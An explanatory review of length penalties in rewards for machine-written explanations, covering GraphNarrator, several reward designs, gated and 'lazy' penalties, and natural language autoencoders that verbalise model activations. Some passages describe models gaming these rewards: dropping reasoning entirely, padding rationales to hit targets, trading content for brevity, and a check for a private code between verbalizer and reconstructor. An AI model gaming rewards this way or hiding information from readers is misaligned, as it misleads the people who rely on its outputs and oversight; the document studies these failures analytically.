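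In a weighted sum, dividing by input length matters even for a single input, because it determines the penalty for each word. With a weight of 1, each extra word of explanation lowers the total by 0.005 for a 200-word input and by 0.001 for a 1,000-word input. A 20-word sentence must therefore add 0.1 to the information scores to offset its penalty in the first case, but only 0.02 in the second.

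### Results on the automatic scores

Pan and colleagues compared GraphNarrator with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3.1 8B, none of which was trained specifically for the task. They also included a GPT-4o version of an earlier method that puts importance scores into words. GraphNarrator had the best simulatability on all three datasets, at 0.95 to 0.97, and the best PMI with the top 10% of input words.

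They report that its explanations were 13.4% more concise on average than those of the next-best method. That average hides large differences:

| Dataset | GraphNarrator's length ratio | Next-lowest ratio | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.315 | 0.318 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 1% |
| DBLP | 0.354 | 0.385 (GPT-4o) | 8% |
| Book-History | 0.506 | 0.735 (LLaMA 3.1 8B) | 31% |

Book-History accounts for more than three quarters of the gain, and the other two datasets alone would average 4.5%. Even without a length penalty, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote explanations on Cora that were almost as short as GraphNarrator's, but they were less informative, with a simulatability of 0.83 against 0.97.

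These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the length penalty, because GraphNarrator's whole training differs from that of the other models. To isolate it, Pan and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time on the Cora dataset. PMI-10%, PMI-20% and PMI-30% are the scores for the top 10%, 20% and 30% of input words.

| Version | PMI-10% | PMI-20% | PMI-30% | Simulatability | Length ratio |
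|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.418 | 0.290 | 0.227 | 0.97 | 0.315 |
| Without the length term | 0.432 | 0.327 | 0.239 | 0.96 | 0.361 |
| Without the input-word term | 0.407 | 0.298 | 0.213 | 0.98 | 0.304 |
| Without the prediction term | 0.419 | 0.311 | 0.241 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| Without expert iteration | 0.414 | 0.284 | 0.225 | 0.95 | 0.357 |

Removing the length term made explanations 15% longer, raised PMI-10% by 3% and lowered simulatability by 0.01. If the logarithms are natural, explanations made the hidden words about 1.52 times as probable with the length term and 1.54 times as probable without it. The penalty therefore does very little harm to PMI-10% or simulatability.

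The length term seems to lower PMI-20% more, since that score rose by 13% without it. A short explanation may keep the few most important words and drop the next most important ones. But PMI-20% also rose by 7% in the version without the prediction term, where the length ratio did not change, so extra words are not the only possible cause. The table gives one figure per version, with no spread across repeated runs, and some of the small differences are probably noise. For example, removing the input-word term should lower all three PMI scores, yet PMI-20% rose slightly.

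The last row of the table suggests that rewarding information alone did little to lengthen explanations, so the length term was not preventing runaway growth. The ratio was 0.361 without the length term and 0.357 without any expert iteration. Adding the penalty brought it below both figures. The chain-rule argument might lead one to expect more growth without the penalty, but the prompt's request for a concise explanation and the small training sets of 50 texts may both have limited it. The last row's five figures are also identical to those reported for GPT-4o on Cora, so the comparison may be with GPT-4o and not with GPT-4o-mini before its training.

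Most of the shortening in the finished explainer seems to come from imitation. Distillation reduced LLaMA 3.1 8B's length ratio on Cora from 0.600 to 0.315, and without the length term it still reduced the ratio to 0.361. So about five sixths of the reduction happened without the penalty, presumably because the student model copied the format and style of GPT-4o-mini's explanations.

The simulatability figures also need caution, because the explanations may have leaked the answer. The published example from the finished explainer opens by naming the predicted category. Pan and colleagues describe masking the label for the training score f_F. If the label was left in for the simulatability test, the explanations gave away the answer, and a length penalty would probably have little effect on the score, because a category name takes only a few words.

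Baghershahi and colleagues later used GraphNarrator as a baseline under its earlier name, TAGExplainer. On Cora, its explanations relied on an average of 1.06 nodes, and the classifier reached its original prediction from those nodes alone in 78.5% of cases. It did so from the target paper alone in 77.5% of cases, so the explanations added almost nothing. However, Baghershahi and colleagues group the baseline with fast methods that do not write descriptive explanations, so they may have tested an adapted version. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the original.

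### The human ratings

Pan and colleagues recruited three annotators with at least undergraduate-level knowledge of computational linguistics. For each method and dataset, the annotators rated explanations of 50 predictions on a scale of 1 to 7. They judged how easy each explanation was to understand, how much insight it gave into the decision process, and how well it preserved the meaning of the texts and the structure of the network.

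The explanations differed most in length on Book-History, where GraphNarrator's ratio was 0.506 and GPT-4o's was 0.768, so GraphNarrator's were about a third shorter. Average ratings for ease of understanding were nearly the same, at 5.0 for GraphNarrator and 4.9 for GPT-4o, although a difference should appear here if length made explanations hard to understand.

A gap of 0.1 is too small to mean much. With three annotators and 50 items, each average comes from 150 ratings. If those ratings were independent and had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the difference between two averages would be about 0.12. Ratings by the same three people are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Pan and colleagues don't report a significance test or how much the annotators agreed.

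Brevity may still have a benefit despite this result, because GraphNarrator and GPT-4o differ in wording and format as well as length, and a harder style could have cancelled out the advantage of fewer words. The amount of reading the annotators were spared also depends on input length, which the ratio leaves out. For a 400-word input, the two ratios correspond to 202 and 307 words, a difference of about 26 seconds at 240 words a minute. For a 100-word input, the difference is under 7 seconds, and few readers would find the longer text noticeably harder.

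Baghershahi and colleagues found similarly small differences when they asked experts to rate explanations of 10 classifications. On Cora, GSPELL's explanations used about 2 nodes and scored 3.2 for understandability. Those of GNNExplainer, an older method that returns part of the network, used about 18 nodes and scored 2.9. The standard deviations were above 1.2. On a network of Amazon products, the shorter explanations used 4.25 nodes and scored 3.25, slightly below the 3.33 for the longer ones, which used 5.71 nodes. Here too, the explanations differed in more than length, because GSPELL also adds prose.

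Pan and colleagues asked annotators whether the explanations were "easy to understand", so the ratings reflect impressions, which are closer to preference than to comprehension. The annotators did not have to predict the classifier's output or spot a wrong classification. The insight ratings have a similar weakness, because an annotator who reads only the explanation can judge whether it is plausible but not whether it is faithful.

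No human test compared GraphNarrator with and without its length term. Such a test would keep the model, format and training the same, so any difference in comprehension would come from the penalty. It would need many readers or a stronger penalty, because the two versions differ little in reading time. For a 1,000-word input on Cora, the explanation would be about 315 words with the penalty and 361 without it, and the extra 46 words take less than 12 seconds to read.

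## Other length terms in explanation rewards, compared on one example

A developer can penalise an explanation's length directly, or use the ratio of its length to the input's length in a way that limits the ratio's influence. The choice affects which explanations training favours. Suppose a 600-token input has three candidate explanations, of 60, 150 and 300 tokens. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and one token counts as one word here.) The ratios are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, so a penalty on the ratio favours the 60-token explanation, as does a fixed penalty per token. Other designs favour the 300-token explanation or treat all three alike.

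### Compression as one factor among nine

The length ratio was already part of a reward in 2021, when Inoue, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize-then-Answer*, trained a model to explain answers to questions that draw on two paragraphs. The model summarises the paragraphs, and a second model answers the question from the summary alone. The reward for compression is 1 minus the length ratio:

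compression = 1 − |E| / |G|

The three candidates get 0.90, 0.75 and 0.50. Compression is one of nine rewards. Others check whether the second model answers correctly, whether the explanation contains the answer, and whether it is grammatical. The total is their geometric mean:

total = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₉)^(1/9)

If the other eight rewards are all 1, the totals are 0.988, 0.969 and 0.926. Cutting the explanation from 300 tokens to 60 raises the total by less than 7%. A zero on any one reward makes the total zero, which is why Inoue and colleagues compare the formula to a logical "and". A five-token text would get 0.99 for compression but a total of zero if it left out the answer. A vacuous sentence that joined the question and the answer would probably still do well, since most of the nine rewards don't check for supporting facts.

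Inoue and colleagues compared the explainer before and after the whole training stage that used the reward, but they did not test the reward without its compression term. During that stage, explanations went from 11.2 to 12.2 times shorter than the input, or from about 54 tokens to 49 for a 600-token input. Most of the shortening came earlier, from training on about 2,400 human-written explanations. A baseline that could only select sentences made the text 4.2 times shorter, which would be about 143 tokens long for the same input.

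When the researchers dropped a training term that kept the explainer close to the human-written examples, the explanations shrank further, to 12.7 times shorter than the input, but the answer score fell from 67.6 to 62.7.

Crowdworkers also answered questions from the explanations and said whether the text gave enough information. Human-written summaries were sufficient in 90% of cases, compared with 72% for sentences people had selected from the input, even though the summaries were about two and a half times shorter. The selected sentences often contained pronouns that referred to something outside the selection. Rewriting solved that problem, so the result does not show that brevity itself helped.

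### A target share of the input

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, penalised extractive rationales for being either longer or shorter than a target. Their model classifies a text and selects sentences from it as the rationale. For a single text, the reward is

R = K(selected) − K(rest) − |s − λ|

K is 1 if the model makes its original prediction from the selected sentences alone and 0 otherwise. The share of sentences selected is s, and the target share is λ, which was set to 0.5 after trials of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

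Assume that the 600-token input has 40 sentences of equal length, so the candidates contain 4, 10 and 20 sentences. If each selection preserves the prediction and the remaining sentences do not, the rewards are 0.60, 0.75 and 1.00, so the longest rationale gets the highest reward. With a target of 0.3, the 150-token rationale would get the highest reward, 0.95, and the other two would tie at 0.80.

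This term penalizes selecting almost nothing, since an empty rationale loses 0.5. But the target of one half is surprisingly high, given that human annotators marked only 9% to 20% of the input in the three datasets used. A rationale as short as theirs would lose 0.3 to 0.4.

The high target may have done little harm, because the model also learned directly from the annotators' selections, and for two of the three datasets the researchers kept only the highest-scoring sentence at the end, whatever the target. They did not report results without the length term. With the whole reward added, the selected sentences preserved the prediction in 97.4% of cases on a fact-checking dataset, up from 85.1%. The sentences left out still preserved it in 83.6% of cases. Agreement with the annotators changed by between −0.6 and +1.1 points across the three datasets.

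### A threshold beyond which brevity earns nothing

A more recent design takes the compression reward of Inoue and colleagues and caps it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a model to reason about retrieved passages and then extract the evidence needed to answer a question. The length reward for the evidence is

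- 1, if 1 − |E| / |G| is at least 0.9
- (1 − |E| / |G|)^γ, otherwise

The exponent γ controls how steeply the reward falls. The paper tests values from 0.1 to 1, and this example assumes 0.5. The 60-token text is exactly 90% shorter than the input and gets a reward of 1. The other texts get 0.87 and 0.71.

The threshold is meant to avoid a trivial solution. A five-token text gets the same score of 1 as a 60-token text, so the term neither encourages nor discourages cutting 60 tokens to five. The reward for correct answers, weighted 0.8, has to discourage empty evidence. Length has a weight of 0.1, half of which applies to the evidence. Shortening the evidence from 300 tokens to 60 would increase the length term's contribution to the total by about 0.015.

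Even a difference this small can matter because Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If the two responses in a group differ only by that 0.015, GRPO gives them scores of +1 and −1, the same as if one were far better. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by never dividing by less than 0.1, which reduces the scores to about +0.07 and −0.07.

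Their smaller model went far beyond the threshold anyway. On the dataset used for training, its evidence was 38 times shorter than the passages, or about 16 tokens for a 600-token input. It still gave exactly the right answer to 41.1% of the questions, compared with 42.0% for a model that read the full passages. A second length term may have helped make the evidence this short. It rewards the model's preliminary reasoning for being long relative to the evidence, so shortening the evidence raises that reward too. Zhao and colleagues tested removing some answer rewards but not either length term. They want short evidence mainly because another model can process it faster, so their results have little bearing on human readers.

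### A word allowance for each feature

*Explingo*, the 2024 system that turns numerical explanations into prose, bases its limit on how much there is to explain. Its input is a list of features, such as a house's floor area, with the amount that each added to or subtracted from a prediction. If L is the number of words in the text, F the number of features and M the allowance per feature, the conciseness grade is

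- 4, if L ≤ F × M
- 4 × (2 − L / (F × M)), if L is between one and two times F × M
- 0, if L is at least twice F × M

With six features and 20 words for each, the allowance would be 120 words and the three candidates would get grades of 4, 3 and 0. With ten features, the allowance would be 200 words and the grades would be 4, 4 and 2. The length of the input makes no difference. The researchers set M at 90% of the longest description of a feature in a few hand-written examples, so the allowance depends on the example writer's preferred style of explanation.

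The total grade adds equally weighted marks out of 4 for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness, so brevity can make up for missing content. Even an empty text gets full marks for conciseness. An accurate, fluent 300-word text covering all six features gets 4 + 4 + 4 + 0 = 12. A short, fluent sentence that correctly describes one feature and ignores the other five gets 4 + 0 + 4 + 4, which is also 12. *Explingo* guards against this by adding a machine-written example to its prompt only if it has perfect grades for accuracy, completeness and fluency and at least 3.5 for conciseness.

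The experiments varied the number of examples in the prompt but not the allowance. With no examples, the average conciseness grade was 0.85. With five hand-written and three machine-written examples, it was 3.99, but accuracy fell from 4.00 to 3.29 and completeness from 4.00 to 3.47. Some of the fall in accuracy was probably a grading error, because the examples in one dataset used phrases such as "the larger file size", which the grading model had no data to check. The highest total came from one hand-written and three machine-written examples, with 3.80 for accuracy and 3.73 for conciseness.

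### A reward for longer explanations

Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, had the opposite concern, that small models' medical explanations are often too short. For a response of n words, of which V are different, they reward

min(n / 50, 1) + V / n + 0.3 if it has sentence punctuation − 0.3 if n is below 5

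All three candidates get the full 1 for length. The diversity term V / n still favours shorter text, because longer texts repeat more words. If the candidates contain 45, 90 and 150 different words, their totals are 2.05, 1.90 and 1.80. The best possible response has at least 50 words and repeats none, which in practice means a length close to 50. The three candidates are for illustration only, since the experiment limited prompts to 256 tokens and responses to 200.

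A response of only a few words scores poorly, but one with almost no medical content can score well if it uses 50 different words. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not measure medical correctness.

After training, the average response to 100 new prompts grew from 34.2 tokens to 62.8, and from 2.1 sentences to 4.6. The researchers compared the content of responses to only five prompts. For a persistent headache, the original model gave brief reassurance and suggested painkillers, while the trained one listed symptoms that call for urgent care. A shorter response would have been worse in this case, although no patients or doctors rated the responses.

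The paper leaves removing individual terms to future work. Its published formula would give the original model's average response a reward of about 1.4, yet the average rewards reported during training were mostly around 0.5 or lower. The program may have differed from the formula.

### Concise, lazy and necessarily long

The table shows what each length term alone gives the three candidates and a nearly empty text, under the same assumptions.

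| Source | Length compared with | 5 tokens | 60 tokens | 150 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoue and colleagues | The input | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Atanasova and colleagues | Half the input's sentences | −0.48* | −0.40 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | The input, with a cap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| *Explingo* | 20 words for each of six features | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
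| Mishra and colleagues | 50 words | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*One sentence, since this term counts whole sentences.

Three of the terms reward the nearly empty text at least as much as any other. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why no uniform length penalty can fix this. It describes a shopping system that predicts a user's next search. During training, a model writes reasoning about the user's past activity and then a search query. Users don't see the reasoning, so the aim of shortening it is to save computation, but the argument applies equally to explanations.

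Reasoning may be short because the case is easy. Someone who buys coffee every month will probably search for coffee again, which takes few words to explain. Reasoning may also be short because the model guessed a popular search without using the user's history. Long reasoning may be repetitive, or it may have to connect purchases in several categories. A uniform length penalty does not distinguish easy cases from guesses, or necessary detail from repetition.

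One of the report's experiments supports the idea that the right length varies. The researchers gave a model either no reasoning or a full five-stage rationale, and measured the overlap between its query and the user's actual query on a scale from 0 to 1. The rationale raised the overlap by 0.023 for inputs that needed little reasoning and by 0.085 for those that needed more. Across all inputs, a short rationale that only picked out the relevant evidence did slightly better than the full one.

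A model can meet an exact length target by padding. Under the reward of Atanasova and colleagues, adding 16 irrelevant sentences to an adequate four-sentence rationale would raise its score from 0.60 to 1.00. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* therefore recommends a one-sided limit, which penalises only text above a certain length. Both *Explingo* and Zhao and colleagues already use such limits, but they apply them regardless of the text's quality.

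### Penalising length only once quality is secured

The remedy in the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* is to apply the penalty only among responses that are already good enough. For each input, the model writes several responses. An evaluation that ignores the length of the reasoning gives each one a quality score Q, and responses above a threshold qualify. If at least two qualify and their lengths differ enough, a low quantile of the qualifying lengths becomes the budget B for that input. A qualifying response of length L then gets

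R = Q × exp(−λ × max(0, L − B) / B)

A response below the threshold gets Q with no adjustment for length, and one with a serious fault, such as an empty query, gets −1. If fewer than two responses qualify, length doesn't count.

The next table applies this to the three candidates, using a threshold of 0.6, a λ of 0.1 and a budget equal to the shortest qualifying length. The last row shows a uniform additive penalty of 1.5 times the length ratio.

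| Case | 60 tokens | 150 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have quality 0.8, gated penalty | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 60-token text has quality 0.3, gated penalty | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 60-token text has quality 0.3, uniform penalty | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

Under the uniform penalty, the poor 60-token text scores higher than the good 300-token one. The gated penalty reverses this order and excludes the poor text from the budget, which rises to 150 tokens. Multiplying also helps because it can only reduce the credit earned for quality, whereas a brevity bonus could make up for poor quality. A further check reduces or removes the penalty if it would rank a clearly worse response above a better one.

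The researchers trained the same model with six rewards, adding or changing parts of the design as they went:

| Reward | Quality | Serious failures | Median reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 62 |
| Uniform additive penalty | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0 |
| Quality gate and fixed one-sided budget | 74.0% | 3.0% | 42 |
| Separate budget for each input | 75.2% | 2.7% | 24 |
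| Self-adjusting penalty strength | 75.7% | 2.6% | 20 |
| Multiplication and ranking check | 78.6% | 1.6% | 14 |

The uniform penalty looked good early in training, with 72.8% quality and a median of six tokens. The model then stopped reasoning altogether in nearly every case. Its queries became slightly better written than those of the quality-only model (0.81 against 0.76 for expression). But their score for grounding in the user's activity fell from 0.76 to 0.39, which a person judging only the writing would have missed.

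The report attributes the recovery in the third row to the quality gate. But that version also introduced the one-sided budget, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A weaker uniform penalty might also have avoided the collapse. The figures come from an automatic evaluation like the one that supplied the training reward, so the differences between versions are more reliable than the absolute levels.

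### The lazy length penalty

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Shorten After You're Right*, using logic and mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They call their penalty "lazy" because it stays off until it is safe to use.

Their starting point is a length reward from the developers of Kimi, a reasoning model. With l for the length of a response, and l_min and l_max for the shortest and longest responses to the same problem, it is

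λ = 0.5 − (l − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

A correct response gets λ, and an incorrect one gets the lower of λ and 0. When Yuan and colleagues used this reward from the start of training, responses quickly became very short and accuracy became unstable. Even when every response is wrong, the reward favours shorter ones, so the model stops exploring the longer reasoning that might lead to a solution.

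The lazy version adds three conditions:

- Only correct responses count, both for the reward and for finding l_min and l_max.
- Every correct response within a set tolerance of the shortest gets the full 0.5.
- The length reward switches off whenever accuracy drops too far below its best level so far.

With an assumed tolerance of 100 tokens and stable accuracy, the 60-, 150- and 300-token candidates get these length rewards, in that order:

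| Correct candidates | Kimi reward | Lazy reward |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.5, 0.125, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |
| 150 and 300 tokens | 0, 0.125, −0.5 | 0, 0.5, −0.5 |
| None | 0, 0, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

The lazy reward is additive, but brevity cannot make up for a wrong answer. In the mathematics experiments, a correct answer earned 3 points, and the length reward changed the total by at most 0.5 in either direction. An additive penalty can therefore be safe if its range is small compared with the reward for quality.

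On logic puzzles, training with the lazy reward gave 93% accuracy and final responses of 535 tokens, compared with 79% and 2,632 tokens without a length reward. In three mathematics set-ups, the lazy reward shortened final responses by 20% to 45% and changed average accuracy by −0.1 to +1.7 points.

Yuan and colleagues also varied the conditions. Counting only correct responses was enough to prevent the worst of the collapse, and all three conditions together gave the highest accuracy. With no tolerance, responses were shortest but accuracy fell. Accuracy was stable at tolerances of 100, 200 and 300 tokens. Leaving the penalty on almost all the time also shortened responses but lowered accuracy somewhat.

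The method depends on a reliable test of correctness, and Yuan and colleagues warn against using it for open-ended writing. For explanations, a gate that checked only the label would pass the unfaithful 40-word account of the restaurant review. The gate would have to test the explanation itself, as GraphNarrator's selection rule does. But that rule compares candidates only with one another, so some explanations can pass even if the whole batch is poor.

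## Natural language autoencoders: charging for each token of an explanation

Applying a length penalty only to good explanations requires a program that can judge the explanation itself. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a method that judges a description of a model's internal state by how accurately a second model can rebuild the state from the description alone. The method, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), uses that accuracy to reward the model that writes the descriptions. A month later, another developer repeated the method on a small open model and added a fixed penalty for each token. This shortened the descriptions by about 40% with almost no loss of accuracy.

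### From activation to text and back

A language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers and updates the list at each layer. Researchers call the list at a given layer an activation. It holds information about the text so far, and often about what the model will write next, but a person can't read it.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates an activation into words and back. It has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, reads the description and outputs a list of numbers as long as the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor's internal state comes from reading a prompt that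 contains the description, so it differs from the activation it has to reproduce. The reconstructor therefore ends with a learned conversion that multiplies and shifts the numbers.

In each training step, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. With h for the original activation and ĥ for the rebuilt one, the basic reward for a description is

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

or minus the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring descriptions more likely, and the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions.

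In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "had to grab it". The model's second line ends with "a starving rabbit". The NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, rebuilt an activation from both the original and the edited description, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the description contained information that the model was using.

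### Fraction of variance explained

Raw errors are hard to compare between models, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and one no better than guessing the mean has an FVE of 0.

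After preparatory training, the NLAs typically started reinforcement learning with an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the ones the paper evaluates reached 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. Raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. A smaller NLA that kitft released as *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* has an FVE of 0.752 on the kind of text it trained on.

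A higher FVE usually came with more informative explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks to test whether explanations revealed information that the activation should contain, and scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task. But the NLA for Opus 4.6 did best on four of the five tasks, even though its FVE was lower throughout training than those of the NLAs for two smaller Claude models. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to use FVE alone to judge which explanations are more informative.

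### The token limit and the inherited style

The easiest way to rebuild an activation would be to copy the input text into the explanation. The reconstructor consists of the same model's early layers, so it could process the copy much as the original model processed the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rule out full copying by limiting explanations to under 500 tokens and using longer inputs. Some explanations still quote sentences from the input.

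Unlike a per-token penalty, a length limit does not reward an explanation for stopping early. The finished NLAs produce about 500 tokens per activation, although the summaries they were first trained on had at most 200 words, or perhaps 300 tokens. The explanations may therefore have grown to fill the available space.

Once an explanation reaches its length limit, however, useless words displace useful ones. Experimenters using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary that their NLA learned from. At first the verbalizer reliably repeated the sentence. But its output was limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is always the same carries no information about a particular activation. The sentence disappeared completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 reinforcement learning steps.

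The rest of the style lasts much longer because of how training starts. A plain copy of a language model has never received an activation in place of a token, so it responds to one with nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to imagine the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The last feature had to describe the end of the snippet. They then trained both parts of the NLA on these summaries before reinforcement learning began, a step they call a warm start.

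During reinforcement learning, a second penalty lowers the reward as the verbalizer's word choices move away from those of the warm-started model. This Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty keeps the text fluent, but it also preserves the short paragraphs and bold headings of Claude's summaries. The reconstruction reward favors a different style only if that style would rebuild activations better.

As with GraphNarrator, a prompt largely determines what the explanations look like. *some observations about nla explanations* analyzes 40,000 explanations from a Gemma 3 12B NLA and describes the same three-part format in almost all of those its author read. The first part names the kind of document, the second quotes and interprets the context, and the third describes the final token. The analysis traces this format to the warm-start prompt, which, for the open models, asked for two or three paragraphs.

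Removing the first two of an explanation's three paragraphs raised the reconstruction error only a little, while removing the last raised it much more. Most of each explanation was therefore nearly redundant for the reconstructor, even before any length penalty. In the Qwen2.5-7B experiments, an NLA whose warm-start summaries contained only the final paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the usual format.

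### False claims, repetition and readability

The explanation of the rhyming couplet uses "rabbit" or "rabbits" 13 times in five short paragraphs. It also gives "rabbit" as the last token of the text, though the model had not written that word yet, and quotes a line about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt. A reader who took the explanation literally would correctly identify the planned rhyme but misunderstand what the text said.

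Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined such false claims by having another Claude model split explanations of Opus 4.6's activations into claims and check each one against the input. About 64% of claims about the theme were accurate, compared with 28% of those naming an entity and 24% of those giving a specific detail. Most false claims were related to the input. For example, an explanation for a text about Korean historical records named a set of royal annals that the text did not mention.

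The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though FVE rose. *interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* suggests two possible causes. The warm start may teach the verbalizer to make things up, since Claude's summaries are guesses about a model's thoughts. The reconstruction reward may also encourage guessing, because a wrong name from the right dynasty still moves the rebuilt activation toward the original. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes reducing such errors by training the verbalizer on preferences between outputs.

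To test whether the reconstructor could detect false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting related falsehoods increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. If that pattern always held, a length penalty would remove unrelated falsehoods first and make explanations more accurate. But the pattern was noisy in individual cases, and a related falsehood can still reduce the error enough to outweigh the length penalty.

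Repetition across explanations of neighbouring tokens helps a reader judge which claims to trust. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final explanation were more likely to be true if they also appeared in earlier ones. They therefore give more weight to recurring themes than to single details. A length penalty that cuts an explanation to its most useful points may remove some of this repetition. A reader would then have less evidence for judging the remaining claims, even if more of them were true.

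All these checks cover claims about the input. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify because there is no text to compare them with.

The researchers also tested whether the two parts of the NLA had developed a private code, in which words carry information that a human reader would miss. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly, which is evidence against a code. Writing quality declined steadily during training, as expected, since the reward does not measure it. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while FVE kept rising.

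Two other edits, removing contradictory claims and compressing the explanation to two or three sentences, reduced FVE substantially. A human reader might welcome both. Contradictory guesses can help the reconstructor by covering more possibilities, but they leave a person unsure which to believe.

### A cost for every token

The developer syvb, in *NLA length penalty* (June 2026), published several NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B, trained with different costs per token. All of them started from the same warm-started model and had 250 steps of reinforcement learning. The reward was

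reward for reconstruction − λ × number of tokens

where λ is the cost per token. The changes below are relative to a λ of 0.

| λ | Length | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 28% shorter | +0.007 |
| 0.002 | About 40% shorter | −0.015 |
| 0.03 | Usually a few words, occasionally none | Below the warm-started model |

At 0.03, the few remaining words usually repeated the end of the input, or just its final token. This agrees with the finding that the paragraph about the final token matters most for reconstruction.

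The 0.7-point increase at 0.001 is probably noise and should not count as evidence that the penalty improved accuracy. The description of *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, an NLA trained with the same simplified code, gives an uncertainty of about 5 percentage points for its own 20-prompt evaluation. syvb's evaluation may have been more precise, but the change is still small. The reductions in length are much too large to dismiss as noise.

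By mistake, the reconstructor was not trained during reinforcement learning, so it never adapted to shorter text. syvb later retrained two of the NLAs without the mistake and got similar results. Explanations at the two lowest per-token penalties were still getting shorter when training stopped, so longer training might have shortened them further.

### The reward for one explanation

Suppose that an unpenalised explanation has 100 tokens and an FVE of 0.70. Applying syvb's percentages gives a 72-token version with an FVE of 0.707 and a 60-token version with 0.685. Add a five-token quotation of the input's last words, with an assumed FVE of 0.25. If guessing the mean activation gives a squared error of 1, the reconstruction reward is FVE − 1. The −1 is the same for every explanation and can be left out, so the reward becomes

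FVE − λ × number of tokens

For the 60-token version at a λ of 0.002, this is 0.685 − 0.002 × 60 = 0.565. The other rewards are:

| λ | 100 tokens | 72 tokens | 60 tokens | 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.600 | **0.635** | 0.625 | 0.245 |
| 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.563 | **0.565** | 0.240 |
| 0.03 | −2.300 | −1.453 | −1.115 | **0.100** |

At the highest per-token penalty, a perfect reconstruction would offset the penalty for only 33 tokens, and any longer explanation would score below an empty one. The collapse to a few words is therefore expected from the formula.

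By the same arithmetic, a 20-token sentence must raise FVE by at least 0.02 to offset its penalty at a λ of 0.001, by 0.04 at 0.002 and by 0.60 at 0.03. If two explanations rebuild the activation equally well, the shorter one scores higher at any positive λ. Even a small penalty can therefore remove text that doesn't improve the reconstruction, especially when GRPO magnifies the difference in reward.

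The right value of λ depends on the scale of the reconstruction reward, so a value that suits one NLA may be too high or too low for another. Suppose that λ is 0.002 and a 20-token sentence reduces the squared error from 0.30 to 0.27. The length penalty for that sentence is 0.04. If the reward is the negative squared error, the sentence adds only 0.03, so training would tend to remove it. If the reward is the negative logarithm of the error, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for the Claude models, the sentence adds ln(0.30 / 0.27) = 0.11, so training would keep it.

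A later NLA, *qwen3.6 27b nla rl*, is instead trained with a penalty of 0.01 for each token beyond 192. This rule would not penalize any of the four explanations above, however repetitive they were. A 250-token explanation would lose 0.58, which is probably more than its last 58 tokens would add to its reward.

### What a decoder needs and what an auditor needs

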